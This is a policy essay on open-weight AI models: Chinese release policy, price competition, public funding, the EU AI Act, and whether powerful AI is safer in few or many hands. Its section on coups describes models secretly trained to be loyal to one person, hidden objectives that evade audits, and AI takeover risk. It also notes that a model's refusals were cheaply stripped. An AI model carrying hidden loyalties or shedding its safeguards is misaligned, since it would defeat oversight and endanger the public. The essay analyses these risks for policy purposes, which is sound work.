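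Webster considers what might make Beijing do that. Dissidents using open models are an unlikely trigger, because reaching many people in China means using platforms that check identities and monitor what users write, and running the best models takes expensive hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is more plausible. When Webster wrote in August, Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at hacking, and officials had evidently accepted the risk of releasing them. K3.1 Pro now performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in British tests. Anyone who wants to attack a Chinese bank can download it, which makes the kind of incident Webster had in mind more likely.

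### If the best models stay in China

A stricter policy has been under discussion since May, when a group of Chinese legal experts proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers. Developers would register basic tools, undergo security reviews for more advanced ones, and either withhold the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. The proposal appeared in a Supreme People's Court journal but has no legal force.

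Such a policy could not withdraw anything already released. Anyone with a copy of K3.1 Pro could keep running and fine-tuning it, and the October draft exempts technology that is already public. Compliance Week expects open-weight release to be Beijing's hardest decision because a release cannot be undone and because open weights are its most successful way of spreading Chinese AI abroad, especially in poorer countries.

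The effect on competition would depend on how far the best open model from another country trailed the Chinese one. If it were m months behind, then

new lag = current lag + m

If m were four, to take an illustrative value, the lag would rise from five months to nine. In the earlier example, a closed company with no other rival gained up to $15 million a month until an open model arrived, so it would gain up to $60 million more. The lag would keep growing if Meta, Nvidia and others improved their open models more slowly than closed companies improved theirs. But some American developers of open models would find it easier to raise money once their Chinese rivals stopped releasing free models.

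The $60 million is probably too high if Chinese companies can still sell API access, because a cheap closed model from China would also limit prices. It would limit them less than an open model does, since many banks and governments would refuse to send their data to China, and Chinese companies short of chips could not serve everyone who wanted a cheap model. Customers would also lose protection against being cut off, because Washington can order an American company to suspend service and Beijing can do the same to a Chinese one. If Beijing restricted API access too, as officials discussed in the summer, the price competition would also disappear.

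If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, criminals and others without state backing would have to wait longer for new capabilities, which would help defenders. With a nine-month lag, even an organisation that needs nine months to prepare would be ready in time. But the Chinese state and its contractors could still use the unpublished models, and foreign testers would know less about them, which would make a secret Chinese lead harder to detect. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 thoroughly because it could download the weights. Through an API, it would see only the model and safeguards the company chose to offer, and it might not see a domestic-only model at all.

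A country that had built its public services on Qwen or Kimi could keep running those models for years, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones. It could move to an American open model if a good one existed, or pay for a closed one. Beijing might also make exceptions. The October draft would ease technology exports for joint training, technology sharing and rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. If Chinese frontier models became scarce abroad, membership would be worth more, and Beijing could reward friendly governments with access to the models, which it can't do when anyone can download them.

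## Is advanced AI safer in a few hands or in many?

Publishing a model's weights takes some power from the companies that hold the best models and gives it to everyone else, including people who want to do harm. Some people worry most that a company chief or a president will use advanced AI to seize power. Others worry most that one user among millions will use it to kill huge numbers of people. Both dangers mostly concern models more capable than today's, so the debate relies more on arguments than on measurements.

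### How AI could help a small group seize power

Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) warns that AI that could replace these people would remove that restraint. A president could demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief even when an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including models the company sells to the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack military systems or design weapons.

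Open models could help most where a few people would otherwise have exclusive access to the most advanced AI. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to fall, either because costs rise and AI speeds up its own development or because a government merges them into one project. Inside each developer, AI could replace the researchers who now use the newest models, leaving only a few executives or officials with full access. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, also warns that concentrated power could be the "default path", because AI continues to require bigger and more expensive data centres. A would-be dictator might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

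Events since April 2025 support parts of this argument. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and METR thinks AI is already speeding up the company's research considerably. But the number of frontier developers has not clearly fallen, and Meta has joined the leading three with Muse Wonder. The coup scenarios also assume AI that beats the best human experts at weapons development, planning and hacking, and some assume an army that has already replaced many of its soldiers.

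Open weights do much less to prevent AI from being made loyal to one person. A general could download a model and fine-tune it to obey him alone. Outsiders may also struggle to find a secret loyalty in a model even when they have its weights. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which teams that could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Most open-weight developers keep their training data private. A fully open-source model would make this kind of check easier because its training data would be public too.

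### Decentralisation with defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts central control because the people in charge may cause a disaster themselves. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he suggests that government-funded virus research may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, a claim that remains disputed. He also criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt them from safety rules.

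Buterin wants developers to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as air filters, vaccines that any modern hospital could make, and software that is hard to hack. He argues that democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attacking is easier, he expects a period of conflict that ends in rule by the strongest.

Buterin criticises people who would simply spread powerful AI as widely as possible. If attackers have the advantage, he says, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in power permanently. One terrible attack with an open model could therefore lead to the concentrated power that its developer hoped to prevent, because frightened voters might accept almost any controls. His argument supports open release where defenders can keep up, but gives much less support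 to releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons while vaccines still take months or years.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for helpful technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that scientists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. By a lucky fact of physics, real bombs need uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. If anyone could have made a bomb at home, someone would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

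The hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a level where such devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from planning an attack, no world authority can reliably stop states, and a few people will always want to cause destruction. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would come close to a black ball, and publishing its weights would make it available to everyone. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned a Canadian parliamentary committee that openly spreading very powerful models "in perpetuity" could make the world unstable, though he favoured releasing every model that doesn't carry such risks.

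Bostrom left it open whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, keeping weights private would only delay the danger, because someone else could develop the same technology. A lasting solution might need policing that could stop any individual anywhere. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that sends video and sound to computers for constant analysis, and he acknowledges that such a system could support a tyranny. Buterin quotes the scenario as an example of how far the case for central control can go. A government with that much surveillance would have much of the power that Forethought wants to keep from any small group.

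Bostrom also considers technologies that are dangerous even when only a few powerful states have them. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, two rivals might destroy each other even though nobody else could build one. Restricting AI to a few governments would not prevent that.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful developers with good intentions can release too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which each member can take the same action alone and judges for itself whether the action would do good. If one member is too optimistic, the action goes ahead even if all the others decide against it.

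Suppose that ten developers have similar models, that publishing the weights of any of them would be a serious mistake, and that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. All ten hold back with probability 0.9¹⁰, so the chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Seven developers are enough to make a release more likely than not. With ten developers, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 1% to bring the chance of a release down to 10%.

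The calculation assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on one flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a release would stay at 10%. Real developers' mistakes are partly correlated, because they share many benchmarks but have different safety teams and commercial pressures.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that when each member of a group could publish a model, members give weight to what the others think. Consider ten members who each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging whether a model is safe. If six had to agree before anyone could publish, a dangerous model would be released only about 0.015% of the time. Requiring all ten to agree would block a harmless model 65% of the time, because a single mistaken objection would be enough.

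The unilateralist's curse matters more for open weights than for closed services because a developer can correct a mistake in a closed service but can't recall weights it has released. The curse is also hard to escape because Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta answer to different governments and have no shared body in which to vote.

### Comparing the two dangers

A toy model can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose n people or groups control the most advanced AI, and each has a chance a of successfully seizing power with it in a given year. If a seizure of power does harm H_f, then

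expected harm with few hands = n × a × H_f

If U people can use an unsupervised model, a fraction m of them attempt mass harm, a fraction s of the attempts succeed, and each success does harm H_m, then

expected harm with many hands = U × m × s × H_m

Take ten million users, of whom one in a million attempts mass harm, with a 1% success rate:

10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.1 successful attacks a year

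Five controllers who each have a 1% chance per year of successful abuse would produce, on average, 0.05 seizures of power a year. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In the table, a successful attack always has a harm of 1, and the other inputs vary. A seizure of power also has a harm of 1 unless a row lists a different value.

| Change to the starting numbers | Few hands | Many hands | Greater danger |
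|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.1 | Many |
| Attacks succeed 0.1% of the time | 0.05 | 0.01 | Few |
| One user in ten million attempts an attack | 0.05 | 0.01 | Few |
| Each controller has a 5% chance of abuse | 0.25 | 0.1 | Few |
| A seizure of power does ten times the harm | 0.5 | 0.1 | Few |
| Ten times the harm, and attacks succeed 10% of the time | 0.5 | 1 | Many |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows. Forethought gives a reason to set H_f very high, since a ruler with a loyal AI workforce might stay in power indefinitely and dominate other countries too. By contrast, a pandemic could kill millions but would eventually end.

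The least reliable input may be the number of attackers. Doubling the number of ordinary users probably doesn't double the number of terrorists, because people who want to cause mass harm will look for a suitable model anyway. A more useful figure is the number of groups that want to attack and lack only the knowledge a model could provide. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* criticises AI 2027, a widely read forecast of very fast AI progress, for leaving out open models. In the discussion under that post, a commenter defending the forecast doubted that many groups wanted to build such viruses, but would become much more worried if ten had the motive and lacked only the expertise. The toy model's starting numbers also imply ten attempts a year.

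One controller is not necessarily safer than five, although the formula for few hands seems to imply it, because changing n also changes a. A company with four strong rivals has more opponents who could expose or resist a coup than a company with none. If a lone controller had a 5% chance of success and each of five rivals had 0.5%, five controllers would produce half as many seizures of power as one.

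There is a bigger problem with using the comparison to judge an open release. Publishing weights adds users without removing the leading developers, who still have newer models. Suppose a release cuts each controller's chance of successful abuse from 1% to 0.8%. It then prevents

5 × 0.002 = 0.01 seizures of power a year

and adds 0.1 successful attacks. A seizure of power would have to be at least ten times as harmful as an attack to justify the release. The case for openness on these grounds therefore depends on how much an older, public model can restrain someone with the newest one.

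### Would a model several months old stop the group with the newest one?

How much a lag of roughly five months matters depends on how fast AI is improving and how many chips each side has. If new models double the useful work a chip can do every d months, a group with a lead of L months has an advantage of roughly

(leader's compute ÷ opponents' compute) × 2^(L ÷ d)

Suppose a company with 15% of the world's AI compute, the upper estimate for OpenAI, faced opponents using an open model five months old.

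| Opponents' share of world compute | Leader's advantage if output doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 4 | 17 |

If progress were slow and its opponents used all the rest of the world's hardware, the company would have about a quarter of their capacity. It would match them if progress were very fast. But its opponents would never use all their hardware together. Several cloud companies own most of it, their customers need it for other things, and a newspaper or court might have only one rented machine. If the opponents used only 5% of the world's compute, they would be well behind even with slow progress.

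Counting work this way also assumes that a newer model is just a more productive version of an older one, but some tasks require a minimum level of ability. In the government tests on Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best closed models often managed, and more copies of K3 might not have helped. An older model would be more useful for exposing a plot, by searching public contracts or checking a government's legal claims, because opponents can warn other people without matching the leader at everything.

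The post about AI 2027 objects that the forecast treats frontier models of early 2028 as terrifying but hardly addresses the possibility that anyone might have equally capable models a year later. In the comments, one of the forecast's authors replied that by then a huge number of superintelligent AIs would be working in the economy and the military, and that they would probably catch terrorists and could limit the damage from any they missed.

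If this is right, it weakens the case for open models as a check on power, because models too far behind to threaten the leaders would also be too far behind to restrain them. The forecast also relies on a small group using superhuman surveillance responsibly to protect against terrorists, and people worried about coups doubt that a small group would do so. A model that can help someone make a pandemic virus today can still do so next year, although better defences may reduce the harm. If open models stay a fixed time behind, faster AI progress therefore makes them less useful for balancing power, while the models that reach the public become more dangerous.

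### Greenblatt's calculation

In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (Greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing their weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

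Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19, which Greenblatt takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thinks the releases would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give

30 million × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

so his total needs an increase of about 0.33%, or some allowance for other attacks. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, as Greenblatt acknowledges, and it depends heavily on how many competent terrorists there are. He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, more than he expects open weights to add to the economy.

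Greenblatt nevertheless thinks these releases would probably do more good than harm. His main fear is that humans will lose control of much more capable AI, and he thinks open weights help outside researchers work on preventing that. He also expects them to make the public more aware of AI's dangers, including the danger of a coup. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Offsetting 100,000 deaths would then require reducing the larger danger by only

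100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion = 1 part in 16,000

With an estimate this high, even slight help to safety research can justify a release. If the estimate were a thousand times lower, the release would have to prevent about 6% of the expected deaths to be justified, which is much harder to believe.

One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide much of the research benefit by publishing small models while keeping the most dangerous ones closed. Someone replied that they expected researchers to use larger models more over time.

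Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, because he thinks they would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He considers it aggressive for a company to decide this alone, and would prefer that an impartial body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, make the decision.

Greenblatt also thinks open release will probably become harmful on balance once models can make AI research methods improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can keep themselves running and spread without human help. If METR's uncertain estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is right, Anthropic may already have passed the first threshold. The estimate reflects models that Anthropic has not released, but if open developers stay only months behind, they could reach the same point in 2027. By Greenblatt's reasoning, releasing the strongest open models would then be hard to justify.

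### Arrangements between a few hands and everyone

Greenblatt notes that open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Forethought applies the same idea to coups. It considers exclusive access by one person or group the worst arrangement, but dangerous abilities need not go to the public to avoid it. Its recommendations depend on the ability:

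| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | A limited group, overseen by several government bodies |
| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems first, then more people |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and planning | The public, in most cases |

A company running a closed service can follow this table by giving different customers different permissions. This does not work for an open release, because one set of weights may contain all four abilities and users can remove the safeguards. Developers can leave some dangerous material out of training, as Greenblatt suggests for research on viruses, but AI research would be hard to separate from ordinary programming.

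Several closed developers under government supervision would avoid some of the dangers of both extremes. An army could buy from more than one company and use each company's models to check the others' for secret loyalties. If a safeguard failed, the developer could repair or withdraw the model. A single national project could protect the weights from theft more easily and might reduce pressure to race, but the government and the army would depend on one supplier. Forethought opposes such centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Government supervision also gives the executive branch a lot of power, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

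Courts, legislatures and opposition parties therefore need access that the executive cannot easily withdraw. Forethought recommends sharing the most capable models with several branches of government and with representatives of all the main parties. If they all connect through the developer's service, one order could still disconnect them. Giving each body its own copy of the weights would solve that problem but create more chances for theft. If ten bodies each had a 2% chance of losing a copy in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be

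1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A legal guarantee of access might be safer, though it would only work if the executive obeyed the courts.

Outside auditors can look for hidden loyalties and warn others about dangerous abilities without needing a permanent copy of the model. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal workings, training data and, ideally, training code. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders deep access and still limit what they publish. Auditors also need someone willing to act on their warnings, which a president or company chief planning to seize power would ignore.

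Buterin proposes sharing the power to stop AI as well as the power to use it. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one with no military affiliation, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every such chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. But each body would have a veto, and if each had a 10% chance of wrongly withholding its signature in a crisis, the chips would stop unnecessarily in 27% of crises. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap because he expects that a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

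All these arrangements depend on institutions that a determined leader might take over or ignore. Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, an advantage that none of these arrangements can fully reproduce. A court or newspaper that lost access to the best models could still use an older open one if it had found somewhere to run it beforehand.

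## Which public policies would build open competition, and what would they cost?

Companies fund nearly all strong open models, and any of these companies can keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026. A government that wants a steadier supply can provide computing power, fund a model, buy open models for its own use, or change the law to make releasing weights easier or more rewarding. Changing the law costs the treasury least, but it can leave others to pay for the damage if someone misuses a model.

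### America's plan for open models

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for "leading open models founded on American values" but leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. To support open models, it recommends that the government help create a financial market for computing power, persuade technology companies to share more of theirs with researchers, and make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. It also recommends a new research strategy and meetings to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The plan sets no budget for any of these five actions.

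The financial market is the most interesting idea, because it would weaken the cloud companies at little public expense. A start-up that needs many chips often has to sign a long contract with one of these companies. If it needs 1,000 chips for eight weeks at $2 an hour each, the computing costs about $2.7 million, but a one-year contract would cost $17.5 million. In a spot market the start-up could rent the chips for just those eight weeks, and with a forward contract it could fix the price months ahead.

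NAIRR has made more visible progress. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), its pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, with help from more than 25 private partners. In September 2026 NSF set up a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with $35 million over five years, according to the centre's announcement (Bruch, 2026). The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply the computing, run a web portal and train users.

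That is $7 million a year, enough to rent only about 400 chips year-round at $2 an hour each, even if all of it went on chips. Ai2 used 1,024 for the larger Olmo 3. A House Science Committee (2026) bill text from June would legally require NAIRR to keep modernising its infrastructure, but buying new chips would still require new funding. At this size, NAIRR helps academics study AI but has almost no effect on the market. It also adds very little to either risk, since nobody could train a frontier model on it.

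The plan relies on companies to supply the models themselves. Interconnects objected that the country also needs organisations that can release strong open models without conflicting with their own business interests. Ai2 is the closest America has to such an organisation.

### What $152 million has bought

The public is contributing $75 million to Ai2's project through NSF, and Nvidia, which sells the chips used in the project's cluster near Austin, is contributing $77 million. Ai2 reports that by May 2026 the work had produced a video model with 8 billion weights that beat its 72-billion-weight predecessor on important benchmarks, and a language model that in some cases needed about half as much training data as earlier ones. In October Ai2 released software for training much larger models that use only some of their weights for each token.

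Ai2 has had more trouble keeping its people. In March it lost its chief executive and some of its top researchers to Suleyman's AI team at Microsoft, GeekWire reports. Its main private funder is also replacing general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and people familiar with the change told GeekWire that the fund will probably favour practical applications over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's "work and mission remain the same". A public grant can pay for a computing cluster, but it is harder for a non-profit to match what Microsoft can offer researchers.

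The grant is also small for the job. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, leaving 18% for the final model. If the whole $152 million went on computing, which it won't, that would leave

0.18 × $152 million ≈ $27 million

for final training runs. This is ten times what Ai2 spent on the larger Olmo 3, and still tiny beside the billions of dollars that a frontier model costs.

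Ai2's models can be useful without being near the frontier. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a departing researcher called them influential although they were "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size. But their influence is on research, and a bank deciding what to pay Anthropic has little reason to care how well outsiders can study Ai2's Olmo models.

### Could public money produce a real competitor?

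Switzerland has gone further than the United States in one respect, because public institutions built its model themselves. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training code and data documentation. The larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, with text from more than a thousand languages. By the usual formula, that took about

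6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training Apertus would take about 4.4 million hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, and would cost roughly $9 million at $2 an hour. In its developers' own tests, Apertus was about as good as the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which was then more than a year old. It gives Swiss hospitals and government offices a model whose origins they can check, but it limits what other AI providers can charge only for fairly easy work.

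The table compares these budgets with an illustrative $2 billion for a frontier model, near the low end of Konwinski's "billions". The figures for Olmo 3 and Apertus cover only the final training, so they understate the full cost.

| Project | Money | Share of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, larger version | $2.75 million | 0.1% |
| Apertus, larger version | about $9 million | 0.4% |
| NAIRR operations centre, five years | $35 million | 1.8% |
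| Ai2's project with NSF and Nvidia | $152 million | 7.6% |
| Nvidia's planned spending on open models, per year | $5.2 billion | 260% |

None of the public projects comes close, and most governments don't try to build models from scratch. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, with figures to January 2026. Of its 50 language model projects, 43 had released weights or promised to. But among the 40 that disclosed how they were built, 23 adapted a company's open model at least in part, most often Llama. The United Arab Emirates built its flagship reasoning model, K2-Think, on Alibaba's Qwen. These projects give countries models in their own languages, but the countries still need Meta or Alibaba to keep releasing open models.

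A government could afford to do much more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $67 billion a year, so a public model that forced its prices down by just 3% would save customers

0.03 × $67 billion ≈ $2 billion a year

which would cover the cost of the illustrative model. The savings would go to customers all over the world, though, while one country's taxpayers paid the bill. Much of the gain to customers would also be a loss to Anthropic. Most importantly, free Chinese models already hold prices down, so the public model should get credit only for any further reduction. If it were merely as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, that reduction might be small, except for customers who refuse to use Chinese models.

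The better argument for spending the money is insurance against Beijing stopping the releases. If it did, a public model of similar quality would keep the lag from growing and give countries something to upgrade to. Matching the best free Chinese model would also add little to what attackers or rival states can already download. A public model that beat it by five months would put more pressure on Anthropic's prices, but it would also put attackers and the Chinese army five months ahead. A government worried about both risks should therefore aim to match the best open model rather than overtake it.

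### Governments as customers

Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. CFG wants them to direct some of it towards European developers of open-weight models, which would support those companies without direct subsidies. If a thousandth of the spending went to these developers, they would receive €2 billion a year, but much of that would pay for computers and support staff. If they kept a fifth for research, they would have €400 million between them, which is a lot more than Ai2 has but much less than a frontier model costs.

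Public purchasing supports the companies that distribute open models, which grants for training models do not. An office that adopts an open model also pays a supplier to host it, connect it to existing software and provide support, and a supplier that has done this for a ministry can sell the same service to a bank. But Europe has few competitive models of its own to buy. CFG puts the models of Mistral, the leading European developer, 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones, and says they cost more per token. If an agency pays 20% extra on a €100 million contract to support a local developer, taxpayers are in effect providing a €20 million subsidy.

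CFG opposes a general requirement to buy open models. It prefers to start buying them in fields where local control matters most, such as cyberdefence and health care, and to ask every supplier for a way out of the contract. It would also give applicants with open projects priority at the EU's 19 AI Factories, which offer companies and researchers time on public supercomputers. This is still a proposal, so nobody knows how many developers it would keep in business. Buying an existing model creates no new dangerous capabilities, though the revenue may pay for a stronger release later.

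### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to businesses that build on their models. It exempts open models from both duties if the developer publishes the weights and the licence lets anyone use, change and share them. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

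The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Olmo 3 is below this threshold, since Ai2's 1,024 chips would have performed only about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations even at full speed for all 56 days. Apertus is also below it. A model the size of Kimi K3 could easily exceed it, but K3's licence would probably disqualify it from the exemption anyway, because the European Commission's guidelines do not accept licences that make some users seek separate commercial terms.

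Developers of both open and closed models above the threshold must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protecting weights from theft makes little sense once anyone can download them, but the other duties still apply. The Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

The exemption therefore does the public little harm, but it also does little for competition, since it saves small developers some paperwork on models too weak to compete with Anthropic's. The bigger gap concerns people who change a model after its release. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing Kimi K2.5's refusals cost less than $500, so a person who did that would be far below the limit.

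Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that lawmakers in American states tend to assume that one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. In recent California debates, open-source developers got lawmakers to revise measures the developers could not have followed, without abandoning the measures' safety aims. Slater adds that winning such changes takes technical and legal expertise in the legislature's discussions. Nvidia can pay for that expertise more easily than a volunteer project can.

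### A safe harbour in return for weights

The leading American companies are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes an antitrust "safe harbour" that would let companies work with competitors on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. In return, a company that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each one had passed an independent risk evaluation.

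The policy is attractive because it would cost the treasury almost nothing, and the companies that already have the compute and the researchers would do the work. A schedule would also let businesses plan around American open releases, which have been voluntary and irregular. The institute expects competition among hosts to push prices towards the cost of computing, as it has with Chinese models.

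Whether the companies would accept depends on how badly they need the protection. Felstead (2025) explains that sharing test results, pooling resources or testing each other's models can raise antitrust concerns if it restricts output, divides markets or spreads sensitive information. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill that would keep such concerns from deterring legitimate security work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether genuine safety cooperation can already be distinguished from collusion under existing law.

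If competition law already lets the companies cooperate on security, they gain little from a safe harbour and won't give up valuable weights for it. If it doesn't, Congress could offer a safe harbour in exchange for the weights, but it would also be relaxing competition law for three or four companies that already dominate their market. Outsiders could struggle to tell an agreement to delay a dangerous model from an agreement to delay a cheap one. The exemption would have to cover security information and exclude prices, customers and, in most cases, release dates.

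The age of the published models matters just as much. K3.1 Pro was about five months behind the closed models when its weights came out. An American model published twelve months after its closed version would be about seven months behind K3.1 Pro and would hardly affect prices for anyone willing to use a Chinese model. It would still help banks and government agencies that are unwilling to use one. To beat the free Chinese models, American companies would have to publish within five months of the closed release, which would give defenders less time to prepare and give rivals better models than they can download today.

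*Position* (2025) proposes a cheaper form of the same idea, which would require frontier developers to publish small "analog" versions of their large models so that outsiders can study them without slowing innovation. A small model would be safer to release and useful to researchers, but it could not replace the large one for most customers.

### Who pays when someone misuses a released model?

The Manhattan Institute's trade would protect developers against antitrust claims. Also protecting them against claims from people harmed by a released model would be much more dangerous. Without that second protection, a hospital that lost its files to an attacker could still sue the developer. It would probably struggle to win, because it would have to show that the developer had been careless and that this had caused the damage. Causation would be hard to show because a criminal chose to attack,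 may have altered the weights, and may have left no evidence of which model was used. Since criminals rarely pay compensation, most of the loss would stay with the hospital and its insurer.

This affects which models companies choose to publish. Suppose a developer expects to gain G from a release, the release causes expected damage D to other people, and the developer pays a share λ of that damage. It gains from publishing whenever

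G > λ × D

If the developer's gain, G, is $50 million and the damage, D, is $200 million, the release does more harm than good, but the developer still profits unless it pays for more than 25% of the damage. A safe harbour worth $100 million to the developer raises G to $150 million, and the developer then profits unless it pays for more than 75%. The trade makes publishing more attractive without making the developer pay for more of the damage, so the independent evaluation has to stop every release that would do more harm than good.

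Congress could ask developers to pay into a compensation pool as well as publish their weights. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and in return the law limits what they owe after an accident. A similar pool for AI would pay victims who could not prove which model an attacker had used. It would also make publishing weights more expensive. Meta could afford this but Ai2 probably could not, so small developers and weak models would need an exemption.

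### Limiting corporate power without releasing weights

Competition law can address parts of the AI market that open models barely affect. A regulator can block a cloud company from buying a model developer, or stop a software company from forcing its own assistant on customers, and publishing model weights does neither. But enforcement is slow, while open models can change prices within weeks. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025, including a ban on exclusive deals for Google's Gemini assistant. Competition law is the better tool for mergers, exclusive contracts and distribution, where market power lasts for years. Openness is better for competition between models, where the leader may change from one year to the next.

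*AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal published by Vanderbilt University, would address a different abuse by barring model providers from unreasonably treating similar customers differently in price, speed or quality. The same standard would apply to the provider's own products. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to block outside software, including rivals' products, from using Claude in ways Anthropic had not authorised. A coding start-up that buys Claude while competing with Anthropic's own coding tool would benefit greatly from this rule, especially if no open model were good enough for its customers.

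The provider could still watch for misuse and ban attackers, so neutrality adds little danger. But a company could comply by charging everyone the same high price. Regulators would also have to find out whether a slow or poor answer came from discrimination or a busy data centre. An open model avoids both problems for the tasks it can do.

Rules on switching cost less and are less ambitious. In the earlier example, switching costs let the seller charge an extra dollar per task. A common interface and a right to take away stored data might halve both those costs and the extra charge. An EU ban on fees for changing cloud provider takes effect in January 2027. A customer who has fine-tuned a closed model mainly needs to take the training examples, because the changes to the weights would not work on another company's model. Such rules add almost no risk of AI misuse and also make open models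 more useful, but they help only if there is a good alternative.

For the most dangerous abilities, guaranteed access to a closed model could be better than openness. A hospital group or a foreign cybersecurity agency could use the best model to find weaknesses in its own systems, while the provider denied attackers access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises a workshop held on 17 June 2026, five days after the US order that shut down Fable 5. Participants discussed an American offer of "assured access" to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. Countries that can rely on open models for most purposes may still want assured access for a few demanding ones.

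This promise is hard to trust because the government making it had just shown it could cut everyone off. The workshop summary notes that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust they need leverage of their own. India has data and Brazil has energy, but many countries have nothing comparable, and a threat to withhold supplies may work only once. For these countries, it would make sense to use assured access to the newest models for cyberdefence and keep an older open model running on local machines in case the United States withdrew that access.

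## Can dangerous releases be limited without protecting the largest companies?

A government that wants to stop the release of dangerous weights can ban open-weight models, or it can require developers to test their strongest models and withhold those that fail. A ban would remove much of the competition that restrains Anthropic and OpenAI, and attackers could ignore it. Testing harms competition less, but small developers may struggle to pay for it, and no country can make developers everywhere take part.

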